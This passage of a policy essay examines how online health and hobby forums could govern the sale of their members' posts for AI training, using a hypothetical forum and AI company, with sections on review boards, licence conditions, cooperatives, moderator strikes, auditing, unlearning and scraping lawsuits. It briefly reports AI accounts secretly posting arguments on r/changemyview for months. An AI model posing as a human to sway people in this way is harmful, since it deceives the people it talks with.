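Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up similar bodies. They recommend funding that a company can't withdraw, fixed terms, published reasons and a clear distinction between orders and advice. They are less impressed by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints a majority of its directors, because the trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms and shareholders can override it. Both men sit on the Oversight Board, so they have some interest in its reputation. They were also writing about AI safety in general, not forum posts.

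Speakers on the podcast were more sceptical. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, said that several other platforms had considered having a board but decided their reputations weren't bad enough to need one. Yoshino had tried to interest other companies himself and "got sort of one door slammed in our face after another". These companies saw the board as belonging to Meta, and they could read its published decisions without paying for them. Yoshino expects AI companies to act only after a crisis.

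Free riding would be less of a problem for a data board. If another health forum copied the conditions in the Lantern ruling, its members would benefit and Lantern would lose nothing. But Klonick's point about motive applies to any platform. A company that is selling data without much protest has little reason to give away the right to sell it.

Critics also worry that such a board lends a company credibility and so helps it avoid regulation. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence of this, and pointed out that the Oversight Board had not slowed the EU's Digital Services Act. His example covers only one law, and nobody can know what legislators would have done without the board.

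### A condition in the data licence

Reddit already puts some protections for users in its contracts with AI companies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the company said such contracts "enable us to enforce meaningful protections", such as members' freedom to delete their posts. Enforcement is up to Reddit, so if a licensee kept a deleted post, the company could sue, but the member who deleted it probably could not.

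The same contracts could make the board's approval a condition of Quillmere's licence. The licence would take effect only when the board published an approval, and would cover only the uses the board had allowed. This is much better than a separate promise by the platform to consult the board, because Quillmere might still have a valid licence if the platform broke that promise. Making approval a condition also gives Quillmere's own lawyers a reason to check that the board has approved.

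The platform and the AI company both have to agree to the condition, but they can normally also remove it together, and both would want to after a refusal. The contract could name Lantern's members as people who can enforce it, but commercial contracts often rule this out, and few members would have the money to sue. A safer option is for an independent trust to sign the contract as a third party. The two companies could then not delete the condition without the trust's consent, and the trust could ask a court to stop them from ignoring it.

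A condition in a licence obviously does nothing about companies that scrape posts without one.

### A trust or cooperative that holds the rights

Members could also pool their own rights. *Data Cooperatives* (Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher, 2025) distinguishes several ways of doing this. In a data trust, trustees hold or manage the data and must act for the people who contributed it. A data cooperative belongs to its members, who usually have one vote each and keep the rights to their own data. A data union bargains with outside companies for better terms on its members' behalf.

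Lantern's members would need an organization that could own rights, as a trust does, and bargain for its members, as a union does. They could give a cooperative the exclusive right to license their posts to AI companies. The cooperative could then refuse a company a license and sue if it copied the posts anyway, although the company might argue that training was fair use. Members would vote on the cooperative's rules and could leave, and the platform could not dissolve it.

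Members have already given the platform a licence to their posts. A later agreement with a cooperative doesn't cancel that licence, so the platform could still sell access to the posts. To prevent that, the platform would first have to narrow its own terms, perhaps to hosting and displaying posts, which means this option still depends on its consent. A cooperative might also cover few of the old posts. If members joined only as often as they answered the British researchers' emails, it would represent fewer than one in 20 of the accounts in Quillmere's request, and Quillmere could do without those.

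Garrido-Merchán (2026) is more hopeful about collective control in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. The paper draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities have managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without private ownership or state control. Unlike catching a fish, copying a post doesn't use it up. But somebody has to keep an archive accurate and free of spam, and people may stop doing that work if they feel that others are taking the benefits.

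Ostrom identified eight features common to long-lasting arrangements, including a clear boundary around the group, rules that the people affected can help shape, and outside authorities that respect the group's right to organise. Ostrom meant governments, but on a forum the authority that matters is the platform. A subreddit has a fairly clear boundary and makes many of its own rules, but its right to organise isn't secure because Reddit can change the subreddit's settings or replace its moderators. A cooperative would give members a legal body that the platform doesn't control, though it would still need the platform's servers.

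### A statute: German works councils

Only a statute can give a board power that the platform did not grant and cannot take back. The Navajo Nation's research board has this kind of power, but German works councils are a closer model because they operate inside private companies.

Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, employees at a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. The employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. Each side names the same number of members, and a neutral chair breaks any tie. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement. If the employer goes ahead without agreement or a committee decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

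The employer pays the council's costs and can dismiss its members only in narrow circumstances. But the employer doesn't always need the council's agreement. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT without it. The employees were using their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed and wasn't monitoring anyone.

A similar law could require a large platform to get an elected user board's agreement before selling posts for AI training. The conciliation committee is the most useful part to copy because it prevents either side from blocking the other forever. A company that badly needs a system can still get it if it persuades someone neutral.

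The comparison is imperfect because a German employer knows who its employees are and where they work, while Lantern's members use false names and live all over the world. A German law could protect members in Germany fairly easily, but a thread may have writers from ten countries. Legislators would have to decide which platforms were large enough and whether a hobby forum run by two volunteers needed an elected board. Passing a statute would also take too long for members who want a say in the next contract.

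### Strikes, blackouts and withheld posts

Formal authority can fail when the people an organisation depends on refuse to cooperate. Klonick raised the example of OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Employees revolted, Altman returned within days and most of the directors left. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman but couldn't run the company without its staff. A platform's volunteers have some of the same influence and can use it without a review board.

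Many of Stack Exchange's moderators went on strike in June 2023 and stopped dealing with spam and complaints. The company had told them to stop removing most of the answers they suspected a chatbot had written, and it had also stopped publishing its data dumps. The strike ended in August, when the company let moderators remove AI-written answers again under agreed rules and promised to keep the dumps available.

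They won a lot, but mostly on matters that affected their daily work. The agreement gave them no vote on data contracts, and the OpenAI deal followed in 2024. That year the company also stopped posting the dumps to the Internet Archive and began asking downloaders to promise not to train a language model on them. The company kept the dumps available, as it had agreed, but set the new terms itself.

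A larger protest by Reddit's moderators achieved less. In June 2023, more than 8,000 forums went private for at least two days over new API prices. Reddit exempted some apps for disabled users and kept access free for many moderation tools. Otherwise the prices took effect on schedule, and Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, shut down. Reddit also warned moderators that it could replace those who kept their forums closed. In 2024, because of the protest, it began requiring moderators to get its approval before making a public forum private.

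The outcomes may have differed because Stack Exchange's moderators withheld skilled work that the company couldn't quickly replace, while Reddit's moderators closed pages that the company could reopen. Stack Exchange could also concede most of what its moderators wanted without losing a contract, whereas Reddit was defending a source of income. Two protests are too few to show which of these differences mattered more.

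A data strike is a coordinated refusal to supply posts, either by deleting old ones or by not writing new ones. Deletion has little effect when a company already has copies. The contributors who tried it on Stack Overflow in 2024 had their accounts suspended, and the deal did not change. Refusing to write is more promising against live retrieval, since a chatbot that quotes new posts needs people to write them, but it does less to lower the price of an archive. New questions on Stack Overflow fell by more than 99 per cent from their peak without an organised strike, and the company still sells its data.

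A data strike also hurts the community's own members. If Lantern's regulars stopped posting for a month, Quillmere might hardly notice, but someone with a new diagnosis would find nobody to talk to.

| Source of power | Who must agree | Who can end it | Who could sue | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Executives | Executives | Usually no member; a regulator if the company deceived people | It can vanish within days |
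| Vote written into the terms | The platform | The platform, after following its own procedure | Perhaps a member | A high turnout rule can make it meaningless |
| Charter with a trust | The platform and the first trustees | Nobody alone, but the platform can stop paying | Whoever has a contract with the platform | Money runs out |
| Condition in the data licence | The platform and the AI company | Both together, unless a third party must consent | The platform, and a trust if it signs | It covers only companies that sign |
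| Data trust or cooperative | Members, and the platform if it is to narrow its licence | Members can leave | The trust or cooperative | Few people join, and old licences survive |
| Statute | A legislature | A legislature | The board or a regulator, depending on the law | Slow to pass, and limited by borders |
| Strike or blackout | Enough volunteers | The volunteers, or a platform that replaces them | Nobody | The platform can change the rules afterwards |

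### Does review need a veto?

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethical review achieves little unless somebody can stop the project. They are concerned with military uses of AI research, but they describe three problems that any advisory board could have. Responsibility spreads along a chain of people until nobody feels obliged to act. An institution that holds back loses money to rivals that don't. And a written review lets everyone feel they have dealt with the risk, even if nothing changes. The Zurich researchers who cited an ethics committee while ignoring its conditions are a fairly good example of the last problem.

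In the paper's small mathematical model, a decision passes through *n* people, and each one after the first cooperates with probability 0.95. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is 0.95 to the power *n* − 1, divided by *n*. With six people, the paper's default, it is about 13 per cent.

In the model, each institution also chooses how much to hold back, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Holding back brings some prestige but has drawbacks, and an institution that doesn't hold back gains more when its rivals do. With the default settings, every institution settles at 0.15. The model multiplies the two results, so even a perfect written review prevents only about 2 per cent of the harm.

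A veto changes the model's result because it sets enforceable responsibility at 100 per cent and restraint at whatever level the veto requires. If the veto requires 90 per cent restraint, it prevents 90 per cent of the harm in the model.

This isn't evidence that vetoes work, because the model assumes everybody obeys them. If the platform and its licensees could be made to comply only half the time, the same veto would prevent 45 per cent. That would still be far better than 2 per cent, but the real figure depends on contracts, money and courts, which the model leaves out.

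The verbal argument has a similar gap. Sahoo and colleagues reason that a veto prevents harm when somebody has identified a credible risk, and conclude that a veto makes harm much less likely. This follows only if reviewers usually spot the risk. If nobody on Lantern's board had wondered what the health insurer would do with the chatbot, the power to refuse would have made no difference.

Sahoo and colleagues' historical examples are mixed. They compare the rise from five to nine nuclear-armed countries since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect with predictions of 20 to 30 or more. The treaty may have helped keep the number down, but North Korea left it in 2003, and the inspectors can't punish anyone themselves. They also write that IRBs have "demonstrably constrained research harms". Studies as bad as Tuskegee are certainly rarer now, but the GAO audit found that federal overseers had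 never measured how well the boards protect people.

Sahoo and colleagues write that recommendations "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors". The Oversight Board is a partial counterexample, since Meta has adopted most of its recommendations. This may be because Meta had no strong reason to resist many of those changes, whereas a platform has an obvious reason to resist losing a contract. A community board can probably rely on advice for the wording of a notice, but it needs a veto over the sale of the data.

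The paper's design proposals are more useful than its evidence. It proposes limiting vetoes to the transfer and use of research, leaving scientists free to investigate and publish. Its sample committee has eight members, needs five votes for a veto, must decide within 30 days and publishes its reasons. Researchers can appeal, and the committee reviews every veto after a year. The paper also suggests writing restrictions into licences, with regular reports and a right to audit.

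### The case against a binding board

Companies often let outsiders veto particular transactions. A bank, for instance, may lend money on condition that the borrower doesn't sell a factory without its consent. A platform's directors might object that they owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, not to volunteers who dislike AI. They can't simply give away the company's income. But American courts usually leave business decisions to directors who act carefully and in good faith.

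Reddit's directors could reasonably conclude that keeping contributors' trust is worth losing some deals, since licensing brings in only a small share of the company's revenue. The objection is stronger for a company like Stack Overflow, which has few new questions to attract visitors and more reason to depend on selling its archive.

Delay is a smaller problem than it sounds, because the platform would lose revenue for good only if the buyer walked away or the contract had a fixed end date. Otherwise, a 60-day review of a contract worth $60 million a year would only postpone nearly $10 million. The board does need a deadline and a rule for what happens if it misses it. If a missed deadline meant approval, a platform could overwhelm the board by submitting twenty requests at once, and if it meant refusal, the board could block a deal by never meeting. Sending late cases to a neutral arbitrator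 would avoid both problems.

The most serious objection is that a few people could block something valuable. Under the voting rule proposed for Lantern, two users could stop a project that everyone else supported, such as a study of which painkillers people can't tolerate. Sahoo and colleagues answer a similar complaint by saying that the alternative to imperfect control is no control. But a board can have binding power over some requests and advise on others, so their answer isn't quite right.

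For non-commercial research, Lantern's board could give advice that the platform must answer in public, while members kept their right to withdraw their own posts. For commercial deals, a refusal would bind the platform but expire after a year, and the company could appeal to an arbitrator chosen jointly by the board and the platform. The arbitrator could overturn a refusal that had no basis in the board's published criteria. This would make the board weaker than an IRB but easier for a platform to accept.

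### What Lantern's platform could sign

The platform should use both the licence condition and the trust, because each covers a weakness in the other. It would sign a contract with an independent trust, promising not to supply Lantern's posts to an AI company without the board's approval. Every data licence would repeat this condition and include the trust as a party. If the board refused and the platform and Quillmere went ahead anyway, the trust could ask a court to stop them, and no member would have to pay for a lawyer.

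The platform would pay the trust in advance. Fees for Quillmere's application are estimated at $3,600, so $1 million would pay the users and moderators for about 275 such requests, though some of the money would go to office staff and lawyers. The board, not the platform, would choose new trustees. The platform could end the arrangement with two years' notice, during which the board would keep its powers. A company is unlikely to give up control permanently, and two years would give members time to argue, withdraw their posts or leave.

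A company probably wouldn't sign even this contract without pressure. If Klonick is right that companies create review boards only when they are in trouble, moderators should have a draft contract ready before the next dispute. Reddit's moderators had their best opportunity in June 2023, when they had closed thousands of forums and the company wanted them reopened. They asked for lower API prices and better tools, and Reddit could grant some of those requests without giving up any control.

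## After approval: monitoring, sanctions and data taken without permission

Suppose Lantern's platform signs that contract and Quillmere accepts the board's ruling. Quillmere may test its chatbot on 20,000 posts inside a secure system and fine-tune a model on posts from members who opted in, but it may not quote new posts live. The board must then check whether Quillmere keeps to these terms, and most of the evidence is on Quillmere's computers.

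### Two years with a licensee

The board can check the delivered data fairly well because the platform selects the posts. The board's office can compare the accounts in the file with the list of members who opted in, and read a few hundred posts to see whether any names remain. The platform should keep a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor can then tell whether a training file found at Quillmere is the approved one.

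Access logs are useful during the evaluation, when Quillmere's staff work on somebody else's machines and the board can see who opened which posts. They are less useful for the fine-tuning file, which goes to Quillmere and its cloud supplier. Both can log every use, but the board has to trust that nobody made a copy outside the logged system.

If a member deletes a post about opioids, the platform should send Quillmere the post's number that day, without repeating the text. Quillmere then has 30 days to remove the post from its stored copy. Reddit's licences contain a similar duty, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit’s DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026). The board would see the notice and Quillmere's confirmation. An auditor could search the stored copy for deleted posts but might well miss an old backup. Removing the post would not change the trained model.

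Quillmere should report twice a year on which models it has trained, who uses them and how often the models repeat posts word for word. The board can check some of this against public information, since an insurer that offers customers a new pain chatbot will probably advertise it. The board relies on the signature of Quillmere's chief product officer for the rest. A false report would itself be a breach, and would be easier to prove than misuse of the posts.

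For a deeper check, the trust should choose an auditor, paid by Quillmere, with a right to inspect the training code, the files and the customer contracts. The auditor could repeat part of the training to check that the model came from the approved file, but no audit can show that Quillmere doesn't have a second model elsewhere. Audits are also expensive for a deal this size. If one cost $50,000, that would be a twelfth of the $600,000 Quillmere first offered, so the board might order one at a random time during the licence and another only after a serious complaint.

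Members would notice some breaches, such as a chatbot repeating an old post, but they would miss others. AI accounts posted arguments on r/changemyview for months before its moderators revealed them. The best evidence of hidden misuse would probably come from a Quillmere employee, so the contract should bar the company from punishing staff who talk to the board.

For a late report, a warning is enough. If Quillmere ignored deletions, the platform could pause further deliveries. If Quillmere let the insurer use the model, the trust could demand fixed damages and deletion of the model. Model deletion has a precedent. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage app, delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos.

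Fines are a weak deterrent when most breaches go undetected. If Quillmere could save $50,000 by ignoring a condition and had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $500,000 for the breach to lose money on average. American courts often refuse to enforce agreed damages far above a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the contract couldn't simply set a huge fine.

The board has more influence at renewal, because Quillmere wants its approval again. The board can refuse a company that sent poor reports, or insist that the company retrain the model without posts that members have since withdrawn. But a company that no longer needs the forum's data doesn't need to renew, and the board would then have to take the company's word that it had deleted the model.

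### Can anyone prove that a model trained on a post?

Testers use a method called membership inference to estimate whether a particular text was in a model's training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it trained on. The tester compares the model's probabilities for the text with those from similar models that weren't trained on it. This comparison is needed because any model will give a high probability to a predictable post such as "hang in there, it gets better", whether or not it trained on Lantern.

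These tests do poorly on large models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran one of the most powerful versions on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions it scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Random differences between training runs could also reverse many of the test's verdicts on single texts.

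A board could do little with a tool like that. A test that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of posts would produce 500 false accusations in a check of 10,000 posts that Quillmere had never used. The board also couldn't easily measure that error rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the tester needs comparable texts that the model certainly never saw. Posts written after the training date may be unsuitable because they mention newer drugs and events, and a test may detect that difference rather than whether the model was trained on the posts.

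One recommendation is to plant random text in advance. The platform could write 20 pairs of nonsense sentences, choose one from each pair by coin toss, and hide it in a page's code, where a crawler would copy it but no member would read it. The other sentence in each pair would stay secret. A model that hadn't trained on the hidden sentences would have only about a 2 per cent chance of giving them a higher probability than their secret partners in at least 15 of the 20 pairs. Such a result would be decent evidence that the model had trained on the platform's pages. But the test could miss such training, because AI companies filter out strange text beforehand and a model may learn nothing measurable from a sentence that appeared only once in its training data. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't provide.

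Live retrieval is easier to detect. Signal Census' *Reddit v. SerpApi* (2026) reports Reddit's claim that it planted a post only Google's crawler could see, and that the post appeared within hours in answers from Perplexity, an AI search company. If a chatbot repeats a long, unusual post word for word, that also shows the post was used, but a chatbot that doesn't may have a filter on its answers.

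Even people who can sue struggle to find out what data a company used. In November 2025 a judge had to order OpenAI's lawyers to share internal messages about training datasets that the company had deleted, Law360 reported. A volunteer board would have only the inspection rights in its contract.

### Why posts are hard to take out again

The certain way to remove a post from a model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. No company will retrain a large model just because one person has changed their mind. "Unlearning" methods try to avoid the expense by training the finished model a little further, so that it gives the unwanted text a lower probability but keeps its other abilities.

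Unlearning often hides the unwanted material in a model instead of removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took models after unlearning and stored their parameters with fewer digits, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness, the models kept on average 21 per cent of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before this rounding and 83 per cent after it. These methods had changed the parameters only slightly, and rounding erased many of the changes. Other methods change the model more and damage abilities that the company wants to keep.

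Removing withdrawn posts is easier for Quillmere than in most cases because it fine-tunes an existing model on Lantern's posts. It can return to the starting model and repeat the fine-tuning without the withdrawn posts. This removes their influence exactly and takes a modest amount of computation, provided the starting model wasn't already trained on a scraped copy of Lantern. There is no similar shortcut for pre-training, where the posts are part of an enormous mixture of data.

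The board should therefore put most of its effort into the decision before training. A penalty can stop a live feed or make a company rebuild a small model, but it can't do much about a large one, and the board may never learn about a violation. If the board seriously doubts that a company will obey a condition on permanent training, it should refuse the request rather than approve it and check later.

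### Companies that ignore the sign

None of these checks reaches a company that scrapes Lantern without applying.

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a small file in which a website lists the pages that each crawler may visit. The major search engines respect it, but it was not designed to control AI training. Its rules apply to crawlers rather than to uses of the data, so a forum can allow a company's search engine and block its chatbot only if the company uses a separate crawler for each.

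*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) recorded how quickly websites began using robots.txt against AI companies. It used archived copies, from 2016 to April 2024, of 14,000 web domains behind three large public collections of training text. Sites that shut out at least one AI organisation's crawler supplied about 1 per cent of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the April 2024 figure was 20 to 33 per cent.

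The restrictions were rather haphazard. The largest sites in one collection barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9 per cent of their tokens, Anthropic's from 13.3 per cent and Meta's from 4.1 per cent. Site owners had blocked the companies they knew, which favours less famous ones. Many sites' robots.txt files also disagreed with their terms of service. Longpre and colleagues described the web in 2024, and they didn't assume that a site without restrictions had given consent.

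Newer standards let a site be more precise. Really Simple Licensing, which Reddit and several publishers backed in September 2025, lets a site attach licence terms and prices to its pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, set up a group that year to develop a common vocabulary for sites' preferences about AI use. A community board could publish its standing rules in such a format, for example allowing evaluation but not training, so that a crawler would find them before it copied anything.

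Robots.txt instructions work only if crawlers read and follow them. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, changed the instructions on a university's websites and monitored 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots obeyed strict instructions less often than mild ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. One university's sites may not be typical, but these bots identified themselves, and anonymous ones are unlikely to behave better.

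American law gives robots.txt files little force on their own. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled that crawling a site against its robots.txt does not violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act's ban on getting around technical access controls (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). A site that wants the ban's protection has to use a technical measure that does more to control access.

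### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit has tried two legal routes against scrapers. Its case against Anthropic relies mainly on its user agreement. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots visited its site more than 100,000 times, and makes five claims under state law, including breach of contract, interference with its contracts with users, and trespass on its servers. Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to a California state court in March 2026 and wrote that the claims included "privacy covenants owed to users". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Anthropic's lawyer agreed that Reddit's agreement allows bots to access the site but not to scrape it.

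That order decided only which court will hear the case, and Anthropic has yet to answer the allegations in full. The choice of court still matters a good deal because fair use, the defence that has helped AI companies most, applies to copyright claims but not to breach of contract.

The other case concerns copies of posts in Google's search results. Reddit (2025) sued Perplexity and three firms that collect search data, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. It alleges that the three firms disguised their bots as ordinary people and collected almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit’s ‘Daisy Chain’ Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports that Perplexity called the link between itself and any wrongdoing a "daisy chain" and argued that buying scraped data is not an offence under this law.

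On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case go ahead. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) gives the date and his main reasons. Google protects its search results with a system that includes CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from bots. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge held that this system can count as a lock even though any person can read the same page. He compared it to a door that recognises residents' faces. He also accepted that undermining Reddit's deletion feature could harm the company, because members discuss addiction and mental health more openly when they can delete their posts.

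About eleven days earlier, another judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. According to Southern (2026), in *Court Dismisses Google's DMCA Claims Against SerpApi*, the judge ruled that blocking scrapers from public results isn't enough by itself to support a DMCA claim. Google may try again. Reddit did better partly because it described specific limits in its licences, while Google had said only that it held licences. internetcases, a law blog, concludes that businesses that clearly document their licence terms and restrictions may be in a stronger position to sue.

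This gives a platform a selfish reason to want a board. Published conditions on who may use Lantern's posts, and a record of the companies that accepted them, are the kind of documentation that helped Reddit. But Engelmayer has only decided that the claims are plausible. The case was still running in November 2026, when Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reported that Perplexity had given up trying to hire a law firm that once represented Reddit. Reddit can also afford years of litigation, which a hobby forum can't.

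### What courts have decided about training

American courts have not settled whether copyright law requires permission for AI training. If it did, scrapers would have to negotiate with someone. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies by 29 August 2026. Harfield's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (2026) reports that plaintiffs filed eight more AI copyright suits in November.

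Two California rulings in the same week of June 2025 mostly favored the companies, according to Ohio State University Libraries' *Fair use and artificial intelligence 2026 update* (2026). In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion and that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. In Kadrey v. Meta, as Contreras (2026) summarizes it in *AI Copyright*, the judge thought such training would usually not be fair use but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly.

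On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeal court to rule on AI training and fair use. It held that Ross Intelligence, a defunct legal research company, had infringed copyright by using thousands of summaries from its rival Westlaw to train a search tool. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) stressed that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. A Stack Overflow contributor could similarly argue that coding assistants compete with the site whose posts they were trained on.

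But Ross's tool only returned passages from existing judgments. The court stressed that this wasn't a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the rule against protecting an idea that people can express in only a few ways. That rule matters for forums too, because there may be only a few sensible ways to answer a simple programming question. The best-known case, The New York Times v. OpenAI, was still awaiting a ruling on 2 November, when publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

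In Europe, a Munich court held in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. The EU's top court has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first such case comes from Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that says Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the court, recommended that it not answer the questions about training. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives as one reason that nothing showed Google had trained on those articles.

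Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, concluded that AI training involves copying protected works, but that applying the EU's text-and-data-mining exception to it does not unreasonably harm their owners. The exception lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. For online material, the reservation must be machine-readable. A "no training" notice could therefore carry more legal weight in Europe than in the United States. Szpunar also advised that retrieving news articles to answer users can sometimes infringe publishers' rights. Those rights protect press publications, so Lantern's members would have to rely on ordinary copyright. The court may not follow his advice.

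For now, a forum can't count on copyright law to make scrapers go through its review board. Technical barriers and contract terms look more promising, and the platform controls both.

### Does this close the open web?

Those barriers also stop people few forums would want to stop. Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that an open web must let people build tools on top of others' sites. If a CAPTCHA turns a public page into a locked one, search engines and archives could be breaking the law by doing what they have always done. The article also notes that Perplexity usually links to the posts it draws on. In a 2026 press release, SerpApi objects to Reddit selling what people posted "publicly, freely, and in good faith", though SerpApi's own business depends on access to other companies' pages.

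Masnick (2026), who wrote the Techdirt article, later complained that barriers meant for AI firms end up shutting out everyone else. Google can pay $60 million a year, but a doctoral student or two people building a free search tool can't. Longpre and colleagues partly support this worry. Sites that blocked AI crawlers often also blocked Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose copies of the web many researchers use, and a few blocked the Internet Archive.

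A community review board could make this worse. Under the rules proposed for Lantern, it can refuse a deal that the platform wants, but it can't make the platform supply posts to anyone. A board with only a veto can tighten access and never loosen it. The platform would need to promise in its contract with the trust that it will serve certain users on fair terms:

- University researchers and nonprofits get posts free or at cost after the board's quick review, or a fuller one for health forums.
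- Archives may preserve public pages, but they remove posts that members delete and don't offer the collection in bulk for commercial training.
- Small developers pay nothing below a set number of posts or a set income.
- Accessibility tools need no application, on the same terms as moderators' spam filters.

Companies would try to use these exemptions. An AI firm could fund a university project and collect the dataset afterwards, so the exemption should depend on what happens to the posts and not on who asks for them. Archives are harder to handle because a public archive is as exposed to scrapers as the forum itself, while one that puts everything behind a login loses much of its value as an archive. A board might let the archive show single pages freely and require an agreement for bulk copies, although some scrapers will make bulk copies without one.

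With these duties in the contract, a board would probably tighten access for commercial training and loosen it for almost everyone else. Paying companies would have to justify their plans, and students would not need a commercial contract. Reddit is doing nearly the opposite by closing its public API while leaving its licensees' access in place.

Being strict is risky because each refusal gives a company more reason to scrape. Quillmere might decide that buying Lantern's posts from a search-data firm was easier than persuading nine people. The platform could make that less attractive by suing, and the board could help by answering quickly and approving reasonable requests. If the board refused every commercial use, honest companies would stay away and the others would take the posts without any of its conditions.
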